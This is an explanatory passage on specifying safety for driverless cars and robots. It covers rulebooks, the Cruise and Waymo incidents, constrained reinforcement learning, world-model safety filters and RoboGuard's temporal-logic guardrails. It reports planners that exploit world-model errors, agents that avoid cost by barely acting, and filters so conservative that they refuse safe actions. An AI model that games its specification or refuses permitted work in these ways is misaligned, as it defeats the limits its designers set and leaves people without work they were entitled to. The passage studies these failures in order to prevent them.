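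In a rulebook system, a rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number. Zero means the car complied fully, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A *rulebook* is a set of these rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie.

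No outcome is forbidden outright, so the planner always has something to choose, even when every option is bad. Each rule therefore has to measure how badly the car breaks it. If a speed rule returned only 0 or 1, then once a car had to exceed the limit briefly, slowing down again would not reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car speeds, or multiplying that time by how far it exceeds the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid hitting someone. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, halving the speed cuts the measured harm by about three-quarters.

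In one of their examples, an object is blocking part of the road and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry on towards the object | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second |
| c: cross the lane line | No | Yes | No | Third |
| d: cross the line and swing wide | No | Yes | No | Longest |

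Suppose the rule against getting blocked comes first, the rule preferring short paths comes last, and the rules about keeping to the lane and keeping a distance sit between them, with no order between those two. The rulebook then ranks a as the worst path and c above d, but it doesn't rank b against c. The car squeezes past if keeping to the lane matters more, and crosses the line if keeping a distance matters more.

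Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let the people writing the specification leave open what they don't care about. For example, regulators could set the main priorities after a public debate, and companies could fill in the rest. But the planner needs a complete order before the car can drive, so someone at the company has to choose between b and c, which is an important decision if the object is a cyclist.

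Ranking the rules removes the problem of the weak penalty, since no amount of time saved can outweigh a collision rule that comes first. But the smallest improvement on the top rule also outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, the best plan would always be to stay parked, which is the opposite of the mistake that Knox and colleagues found. Designers could have the rule count only the part of the risk above a threshold such as 1%, but then they have to choose the threshold.

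Designers can also end up using weights for rules of equal priority. Censi and colleagues allow them to merge two such rules by adding the violation scores with any positive weights, but the designers must then decide again how much of one violation equals how much of the other.

The order itself can be questionable. In another of their examples, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They treat any collision that is the car's fault as worse than any collision that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. That seems reasonable here, but because the ranking ignores severity, it would also make the car choose a 60 km/h crash that someone else has caused over scraping an oncoming car at 5 km/h, which would be its own fault.

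Rulebooks are also hard to extend. Censi and colleagues prove that designers can add a rule without disturbing earlier decisions if they give it the lowest priority. A rule added higher up may reverse choices that the designers had already tested. Engineers often discover after an accident that a safety rule is missing, and such a rule seldom belongs at the bottom.

### The Cruise collision

A rule can also be reasonable and still cause harm because the car applies it in the wrong situation. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, to a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's findings, as summarised in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* and by Fortune (2024), give this sequence:

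1. The Cruise car correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian and a human-driven car near her.
2. The human-driven car hit the woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
3. The Cruise car hit her and stopped.
4. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.
5. Because of this, the car began to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there. The woman was pinned underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet.

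She survived with severe injuries.

The car's perception failed first, and Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from the report: the car did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The last error may have mattered because the car was trying to reach the outermost lane, and a car that misjudges its position may keep moving when it doesn't need to.

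The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the planner then did what its designers wanted after a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor knock from the side, since a car standing in a traffic lane is a danger to others.

The rule was still at fault because it let one uncertain judgement decide whether the car moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 99% sure that nobody is under the car, and that blocking the lane counts as a harm of 1 and dragging a person as a harm of 10,000. Moving then has an expected harm of 100, compared with 1 for staying still, so the car should stay still. It should move only if the software is more than 99.99% sure. A rule that acts on the most likely type of collision ignores this difference in harm.

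Weighing the probabilities would help only if the software estimated them accurately, and software that misclassifies a collision may well assign a high probability to the wrong classification. A cruder rule might be safer. The car had been tracking the pedestrian before either collision, so its designers could have required it to stay still after any impact until it had located everyone it had recently detected nearby. This rule would sometimes leave cars blocking the road unnecessarily, possibly in the way of an ambulance, which is a real problem but a much smaller one than driving into or over an injured person.

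The investigators were not entirely independent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent's account favours Cruise by attributing the first impact to the other driver. But its main technical finding, that Cruise's own software made the injuries worse, goes against Cruise's interests.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that, at a meeting the morning after the collision, the company had not disclosed that its car had moved forward and dragged the woman. LeCun's plan to correct objectives after bad behaviour depends on people finding out what the machine did. Here the regulators first heard mainly about the car's stop, not the pullover that dragged the woman, which was the behaviour that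 needed correcting.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with a rule that is much easier to state. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until it has finished. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and went past the stop arm on the other side.

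NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* in December 2025. Its software was designed to stop for school buses and to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour, then drove past the stop arm.

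Waymo had used both features without this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions made the cars more likely to classify themselves as being in the way. This brought the rule about stopping into conflict with the rule about obstruction, although nobody had changed either rule. Engineers who retested only the parts of the specification they had edited would have missed the conflict.

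The update remedied this by changing the priorities so that avoiding obstruction no longer took precedence over staying still for a school bus. A rulebook with the two rules in the right order would have prevented this particular failure, if its designers had foreseen that the rules could conflict. Human drivers rarely need to be told the order, because they understand that no one needs to clear the way for a bus with its stop arm out.

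Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. It then recalled the software of 3,067 cars, which in this case meant reporting a repair it had already made. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 during the autumn. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish updating the fleet until 17 November, but that can't explain what happened in January.

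The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

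The car behaved much as the Cruise car should have. It stopped and stayed still until a person had checked, rather than relying on its own uncertain judgement, but the person was wrong. Asking a human is a guardrail only if the human sees enough to answer and has a reason to be careful. A car that has already stopped for a bus should arguably need more than a one-word answer from a remote worker before it moves. The designers could have made the car stay put whenever its sensors still showed a possible stop arm, though it would then have sometimes waited a long time behind parked buses.

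In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo replies that it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

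Both could be true, because the January incident had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The update may have resolved the conflict between the two rules but left other ways of failing. Waymo may since have dealt with those too, but a lack of citations is fairly weak evidence that it has, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it.

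On 30 November 2026 Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. In one case, police were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder.

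These failures resemble the school-bus cases. A lane is normally open and a green light normally means go, but a row of cones or an officer's raised hand overrides the usual rule. Designers can easily write a rule that the officer has priority, but the car must also recognise the officer, work out whom the gesture is for, and remember the instruction after the hand goes down.

California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide until its cars could handle closed lanes reliably. This guardrail is crude but robust, because a car can follow it by checking a map for freeways on its route and doesn't have to recognise a closed lane.

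### The overall record

Accounts of failures give a poor idea of how safe the cars are overall. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. In December 2025 it also claimed twelve times fewer (about 92% fewer) injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). These are the company's own figures, and such comparisons depend on matching the roads, the weather and the severity of the crashes. But the claimed differences are large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse them.

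The number of school-bus violations should also be compared with the distance driven. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when the 12 citations occurred, the fleet covered roughly 14 million miles, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so a more useful figure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally, compared with the share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often humans pass stopped buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Humans do so often. On the January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

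A low crash rate doesn't excuse the violations, because it doesn't measure them. If a car illegally passes a school bus a hundred times without hitting anyone, the crash rate doesn't rise, even though each pass puts children at risk. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car did strike and injure a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, though no bus was involved. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into that incident.

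A single software fault can also make a whole fleet of driverless cars repeat the same mistake. A human driver who ignores school bus stop arms is one among millions, but Waymo's August release gave the same fault to more than 3,000 cars within weeks. Once engineers had found the cause, the repair reached every car in under two weeks.

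## Planning with a learned world model under a safety limit

Waymo's engineers corrected the school-bus fault only after their cars had driven past real buses. A robot that learns by trial and error has this problem from the start, because it has to break some rules to find out which actions break them. Many researchers therefore have the robot learn a world model, so that it can test bad plans without carrying them out. They also set an explicit limit on how much harm its plans may do, though this limit is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

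### A budget for harm

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. This is the kind of planning problem Russell described for his coffee robot, with a second number attached to every step. The reward r still measures progress on the task. The cost c measures only harm, for example 1 for each step on which the robot touches something it shouldn't. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that

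maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ C

E stands for the average over many runs and C is the budget. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

A common way to enforce the budget is a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. Call the expected total reward J_R and the expected total cost J_C. The agent then maximises

J_R − λ × (J_C − C)

while the computer adjusts λ. If the policy costs more than C, λ rises, and if it costs less, λ falls, though never below zero.

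In the earlier example, route A takes 10 seconds with a 2% risk of collision, and route B takes 14 seconds with a 0.1% risk. Suppose a car makes the trip every day with a budget of 1% average risk, and the computer adjusts the penalty weight w in the same way as λ. Each trip on A is one percentage point over the budget and raises w by 10. Each trip on B is 0.9 points under it and lowers w by 9. If w starts at 180, the car takes A until w rises above 211, then switches to B until w falls back below 211, and the cycle repeats. In the long run, the car takes A on 9 out of every 19 trips.

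The average risk is then exactly 1%, as the designers asked, but on nearly half its trips the car takes a route with twice that risk. This happens because of how the designers stated the problem, not because of the adjustment method. Mixing A and B in these proportions is the best solution to that problem, with an average time of 12.1 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for route C, which has a risk of 0.9%. A limit on the risk of each trip would have ruled out A.

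The average can also be low even when the worst run is very harmful. If 99 runs cause no harm and one causes 100 units, the average is 1. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a budget for average cost, a limit on the probability of an event, and a rule that every run must obey. They point out that a theorem about averages or probabilities doesn't guarantee zero violations in any particular run. Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ at 0.99, harm 500 steps ahead counts for less than a hundredth of the same harm now.

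### How search exploits prediction errors

The planner can't observe a plan's true harm in advance, so it chooses the plan with the best prediction, which favors plans whose harm is underestimated. Suppose every plan has a true harm of 5 and the safety limit is 2, so no plan is acceptable. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

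| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the plan that looks cheapest | Chance that at least one plan appears to meet the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | Almost 100% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A planner that compares 10 plans will nearly always correctly reject them all. A planner that compares 1,000 will usually find one with a predicted cost below 2 and carry it out, but the actual cost will be 5. This is model exploitation, and Byrnes made the same argument about LeCun's critic.

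Plans differ in their true costs, so searching more of them does help find a better one. If true costs also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the plan chosen from 10 has a true cost about 1.1 below average and an estimated cost 2.2 below. For the plan chosen from 1,000, the figures are 2.3 and 4.6. The extra search finds a better plan, but the model underestimates that plan's cost by more. This may be a good trade for a planner that only ranks plans, but it is a worse one for a planner that has to stay under a limit, because the limit applies to the true cost.

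A learned model's errors aren't independent either. Similar plans tend to share the same error, so 1,000 near-copies of one plan give the planner far fewer errors to exploit than 1,000 different plans. But very large errors are probably more common in unfamiliar situations than a normal distribution implies.

A better model reduces the bias in proportion to the standard deviation of its errors. Halving that standard deviation brings the underestimate with 1,000 plans down to 1.6, about what the original model gives with 10. Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans are familiar, with errors of only 0.1, and 100 are unfamiliar, with errors of 1. If all have the same true cost, the planner will nearly always pick an unfamiliar plan, because the lowest estimate among those is 2.5 too low, while the lowest among the familiar ones is only 0.3 too low. If three times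 the standard deviation is added to each estimate, the planner will usually pick a familiar plan instead, because the lowest unfamiliar estimate is now 0.5 too high and the lowest familiar one is about right.

This works only if the system can identify which of its predictions are uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite research on a method called COMBO showing that unreliable explicit uncertainty estimates impaired performance in some settings.

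### CAP: a margin for model error

Ma and colleagues built this remedy into a CMDP. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted cost of each action with

c(s, a) + κ × u(s, a)

where u measures how uncertain the model is about the action's result, and κ sets the size of the margin. They prove that if the margin is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors everywhere, any policy that meets the budget with the inflated costs also meets it in reality.

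For small worlds, where a computer can count how often it has tried each action in each state, they derive a margin that is large enough with high probability, but it is often so large that no policy qualifies. In practice they set the margin to κ divided by the square root of the number of tries, so an action tried 100 times gets a tenth of the margin of an action tried once. After each run they compare the actual harm with the safety limit and change κ in proportion to the difference. κ sets how much to distrust the predicted harm, and is separate from a multiplier such as λ, which sets how much that harm counts against reward.

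The first test of CAP used 100 randomly generated grids of 64 squares. CAP came close to the best possible reward and never exceeded the cost limit during training. A version with no margin also learned a good policy, but it exceeded the limit most often along the way. Versions with a fixed κ had average costs below the limit from the second round of training onwards, which made them look safe, but their violations kept accumulating because a margin that suited one grid was too small for another.

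In the first of two harder tests, a simulated two-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, set at half the average speed of an agent trained without a limit. In the second, a car had to drive round a racetrack using only an overhead picture. Each step on which a wheel skidded counted as one violation, and none were allowed. The table compares CAP with two methods without a world model, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, and with PPO, which ignores the limit.

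| Test and method | Reward | Cost at the end of training | Training runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (limit 152), CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| Running, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| Running, FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Running, PPO | 2,791 | 297 | 378 of 1,000 |
| Racing (limit 0), CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
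| Racing, FOCOPS | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |
| Racing, PPO | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 of 1,000 |

CAP did less harm than the competing methods while learning, mainly because it needed far less practice. But it skidded in nearly half of its training runs on the racetrack, and it still skidded occasionally at the end of training. The proof doesn't cover these tests. When the input is images, there are too many states to count, so Ma and colleagues used the disagreement among several models as a rough measure of uncertainty. Adjusting κ adds caution only after a run has gone over the budget.

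PPO-Lagrangian skidded least on the racetrack, but it earned less reward than random driving, which scored 3.9, so it had probably learned to avoid skidding by hardly driving. The runner's speed limit applies to its average speed over a whole run, so a run could stay within the limit even if it included a short sprint that would damage a real robot.

### SafeDreamer: planning from camera images

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites LeCun's architecture as a forerunner and implements something fairly close to part of it. Its agent learns a world model from camera images, and the model predicts both the reward and the cost of each future state. One critic estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan, and another estimates the cost.

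One version of SafeDreamer plans at every step:

1. Generate about 500 sequences of actions, each 15 steps long.
2. Predict the reward and cost of each sequence with the world model.
3. Keep the sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit, and pick those with the highest reward. If too few are within the limit, pick those with the lowest cost instead.
4. Generate new sequences similar to the ones picked. After six rounds, carry out the first action of the result.

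The planner therefore always has an action to take, even when every plan looks harmful. One variant also subtracts λ times the long-term cost in the third step. Another uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy inside the world model, and the policy then responds to each image directly, without searching, much like LeCun's Mode-1.

The main tests came from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a goal, pushes a box or presses buttons. The robot receives a safety penalty for entering marked hazard areas, hitting pillars, touching or moving fragile vases, or touching moving objects called gremlins. It starts each run in a safe place, so it could avoid every penalty by staying still.

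Across five of these tasks, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, with 94.3% less safety cost. Huang and colleagues describe the result as "nearly zero-cost". Results were similar in other tests. On a simulated Formula One track, the average cost per run was 0.43, compared with 56 for DreamerV3, the same kind of agent without a limit, but the reward was also lower, at 25 compared with 32.

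The remaining costs matter more in some settings, such as driving. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test runs on the road it had trained on, and it learned to wait when the traffic ahead was dense. Its average cost was 2.2, where each step spent colliding or off the road counts as 1. That was much better than the 14.1 of an agent trained with a simple penalty, but a real car with this record would not be allowed on the road.

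For the camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 instead of 0 to allow for errors in the cost model. The planner multiplies a plan's average predicted cost per step by the length of a run, which is 1,000 steps. If the model predicted a cost of 0.001 per step even when the robot was safe, the total would be 1, and a limit of 0 would exclude every plan. A limit of 2 avoids this and still excludes a 15-step plan with a single predicted contact with a cost of 1, which counts as about 67. However, it can also allow plans that cause a small amount of real harm.

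Accurate predictions alone did not make a planner safe. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its world model, without a critic. It struggled in the task with moving objects because its plans were too short. The quality of the model still mattered. When they stopped training SafeDreamer's model to reconstruct the camera image, the agent's safety violations no longer fell.

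### Who supplied the cost

In all these experiments, the benchmark scored the harm of every step during training. Someone had already decided that touching a vase is harmful and built a detector for it into the simulator. Success therefore shows that an agent can respect a limit it has been given, but not that the limit covers the right things. The method could work perfectly and keep the recorded harm at zero while a robot in Safety-Gymnasium caused harm that the simulator didn't count. The tests also add all kinds of harm into one total, so entering a hazard area and moving a vase count toward the same limit.

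Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their survey of world-model safety research. A margin like CAP's may help when the model underestimates a hazard, but only if the cost includes that hazard. They conclude that CAP and SafeDreamer provide evidence about planning and behaviour under the specified costs, but do not show that those costs cover every hazard of real use.

Most of the evidence in the survey's 163 works is about individual parts of the problem. Some studies measure whether a model predicts well, and others whether a robot had an accident. Wang and colleagues found few that traced an error from a wrong prediction, through the choice of a plan, to its consequences. Few measured both how confident a model was about hazardous actions and how risky the resulting plans were. The survey also found little evidence about whether a system stays safe after repeated updates to its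 model, and Waymo's school-bus fault arose through such an update. Wang and colleagues note that these gaps are in the works they reviewed and may not hold for all published research.

A useful test for a prediction error may be whether it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are acceptable or which looks safest. Getting the colour of every car wrong may not affect any plan, but misplacing one pedestrian by a metre could make a dangerous plan look acceptable, even if the model is otherwise almost perfect.

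### Rules that resist equations

A simulator can easily detect contact with a vase. It is much harder to write a formula for whether a robot is about to spill a bag of sweets, because that depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets are inside it and how fast the arm is moving. But people can see at once when a bag has spilled, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use this ability to build a *latent safety filter* in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. "Latent" refers to the world model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it compresses each camera image.

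They train the world model on recordings of a robot's actions and their results. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to give each internal state z a number ℓ(z), which is negative if the failure has happened. Detecting a spill isn't enough to prevent one, so the filter also computes a value V for each state:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over all actions the robot could take. V therefore measures the worst moment on the best path still available. The *safe set* contains the states where V isn't negative, from which the robot can still avoid failure.

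Suppose a robot has lifted an open bag by its closed end, and nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 0.8. Pulling further leads to a state with a value of −0.5, and lowering the bag leads to one with a value of 0.4, so V is 0.4 and the current state is safe. If the robot keeps pulling anyway, the bag moves faster. Pulling again would then lead to a value of −0.9 and lowering the bag to −0.5, so V is −0.5. This means the robot can no longer prevent a spill, even though the sweets are still in the bag.

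A CMDP adds up costs over time and averages them over runs, whereas this calculation uses only the worst moment, so harmless steps can't make up for a failure. While the robot is working, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value of the next state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. The filter can check actions from any source, including a person with a remote control. Other researchers have built predictive guardrails for software agents on a similar principle.

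### Blocks and Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter, using images, kept the car safe in 240 of the 250 starting positions from which it could avoid the obstacle. A filter given the car's exact position did so in 246.

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

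| Method | Picked up the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for knocking blocks over | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Penalty, plus a filter limiting estimated risk to 10% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Penalty, plus a filter limiting estimated risk to 5% | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Penalty, plus the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Even after the researchers tuned the penalty's weight, the robot knocked over a block in more than a third of the 50 trials. Limiting the estimated risk to 5% mostly stopped the robot from finishing its task, and it still had more accidents than with the latent filter. But the robot still knocked over blocks in a fifth of trials with the latent filter, so the filter isn't a hard constraint in practice, even though the calculation behind it treats failure as absolute.

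Finally, Nakamura and colleagues had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. Their training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. To get a robot that lifted the bag badly, they trained it on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so lifting it by the wrong end spilled nothing. With an open bag, this robot spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single Skittle in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The filter didn't hinder a robot that already lifted the bag well, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

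There were few runs, but the improvement is large, and nobody had to write an equation for spilling. Instead, someone had to spill the Skittles 150 times to provide training examples. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that the model needs some unsafe examples to learn from. Spilling Skittles does little harm, but a robot that works near people can't collect its examples by injuring them.

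### Unfamiliar situations

The filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed when they switched to M&M's, which were out of distribution in their physics as well as their appearance. Those bags are stiffer, and the sweets inside have different weights. With one bag, the filter began to intervene, but too late to prevent the spill. They suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the part of the model that predicts movement had learned only how Skittles bags behave.

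A world model can even predict that an unfamiliar hazard is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered one of two dangerous areas. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would teleport to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car proceed.

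Their solution is to count a state as a failure if the world model had too little data to predict it reliably. They train several models to predict the next state and measure how much the models disagree. The measure excludes randomness that all the models predict, as with a coin toss, and captures disagreement caused by a lack of data. If this disagreement is above a threshold, the filter steers the robot away before it reaches the state. They report that this worked in simulation and on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where a tower can collapse in far more ways than any training set will contain.

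Seo and colleagues set the threshold using familiar data because, by definition, they have no examples of what the model has never seen. Their statistical guarantee is therefore that the filter will rarely flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It doesn't cover how often the filter will detect an unfamiliar one, and several models trained on the same data may make the same wrong prediction.

The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of possible states, and it rates safety by the worst of them. This should help with a stiff bag that moves strangely from the first touch, but it helps less when the first large error is the accident itself. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that existing filters rely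 on the model's standard prediction both when researchers compute V and when the robot acts. It proposes modelling the disturbances that could make the outcome differ from that prediction.

A safety filter can also be too cautious, refusing so much that the robot can't work. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) traces part of this excess caution to the world model's internal representation. A world model learns to keep what helps it predict its own next state, and it may discard information about an obstacle that rarely matters. A safe scene and a dangerous one can then have the same internal state, so the filter has to refuse both or allow both.

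Grouping similar states and actions into cells shows how much the safe and dangerous examples overlap. If 200 out of 1,000 safe examples share a cell with a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20% of safe actions to stop every dangerous one. Of three designs compared on a navigation task, the one that trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone, beside an unchanged world model, had the least overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But no encoder can detect a hazard that the camera doesn't show.

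Mootz and colleagues can also guarantee a chosen limit on the probability that a filter accepts a dangerous action. To set the threshold for a 5% limit, they need at least 19 recorded dangerous actions that were not used in training. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999. The guarantee also assumes that the dangers the robot meets resemble the recorded ones, and the M&M's did not. This assumption may also fail with a strong planner. If the planner can consult the filter while it searches, it will tend to find the dangerous actions that the filter wrongly accepts, just as it finds the plans whose costs the world model underestimates.

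## Robots given safety rules in ordinary language

Nakamura and colleagues had to record 150 spills to teach their filter what spilling Skittles looks like. It would be much easier to tell the robot not to spill them. With language models, a robot can now take a rule written in English and usually respond to it sensibly.

A planner can't directly use a safety rule written in ordinary language. Suppose the rule is "do not block an exit", and the robot's map of the building shows five objects labelled "door", one of which opens onto a cupboard. The robot has to work out which of the others are exits, where it would be in the way, and whether stopping there for ten seconds counts as blocking. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the term *semantic grounding* for linking an instruction to particular objects, properties and relations in a scene. A robot told to find a cup and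 wash it must pick out the right cup from several similar ones. It also needs an observable test of whether the cup is clean, just as the safety rule needs one for whether an exit is blocked.

### How RoboGuard works

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, does this grounding while the robot is working. The robot's planner is itself a language model. It writes a plan as a list of commands, such as goto(hall_1), instead of searching through many plans and scoring them. RoboGuard then checks the list:

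1. Before the robot starts, its designers write some general rules and describe the commands it can carry out. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its sensors build a map. This lists the *regions* where the robot can go, the objects it has recognised, which regions are connected, and which region gives access to each object.
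3. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in turn, and writes constraints on particular commands. It never sees the user's request, so a cleverly worded request can't persuade it to drop a rule.
4. A conventional program compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out. If not, the program discards the plan and returns only the constraints.

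Ravichandran and colleagues call the map a "world model", but it records what is in the building now and predicts nothing.

The procedure they print accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, although they describe this last step as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows. If only the tenth step of a plan is forbidden, the procedure rejects the nine harmless steps too. When the constraints are all prohibitions, the robot can satisfy them by doing nothing, as Weld and Etzioni's softbot could. The rulebooks for cars are more flexible because they let the car choose the least bad plan.

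### One rule in temporal logic

RoboGuard writes its constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "at every step", F means "at this step or a later one", ! means "not", and -> means "if … then". For example, G(!goto(region_1)) forbids the robot from ever going to region 1.

A complete ban is too strict for exits, since the robot may need to use the doorway. RoboGuard's instructions to its language model suggest a different pattern for rules about blocking. If doorway_1 is the region in front of exit_door_1, "do not block an exit" becomes:

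G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))

In words, whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later do something other than go to the doorway. This sounds right, but doing something else isn't the same as leaving. A stricter version requires the robot to go back to the hall:

G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(goto(hall_1)))

Four invented plans show the difference:

| Plan | Suggested pattern | Stricter version | Does the robot end up in the doorway? |
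|---|---|---|---|
| goto(doorway_1), goto(hall_1) | Allows | Allows | No |
| goto(doorway_1) | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| goto(doorway_1), answer("The door is shut") | Allows | Rejects | Yes |
| inspect(exit_door_1) | Allows | Allows | Yes |

In the third plan, the robot drives to the doorway, answers the user's question and stays there. Answering is not a goto command, so it satisfies the suggested pattern.

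Neither formula catches the fourth plan. According to the robot's list of commands, inspecting an object includes driving to the region connected to it, so the robot reaches the doorway without a goto command. This is the ramification problem again. If the designers notice this side effect, they can fix this case by adding inspect(exit_door_1) to the left-hand side of the stricter formula. RoboGuard's language model might well detect the side effect and add the command unprompted, since it has access to the command's description.

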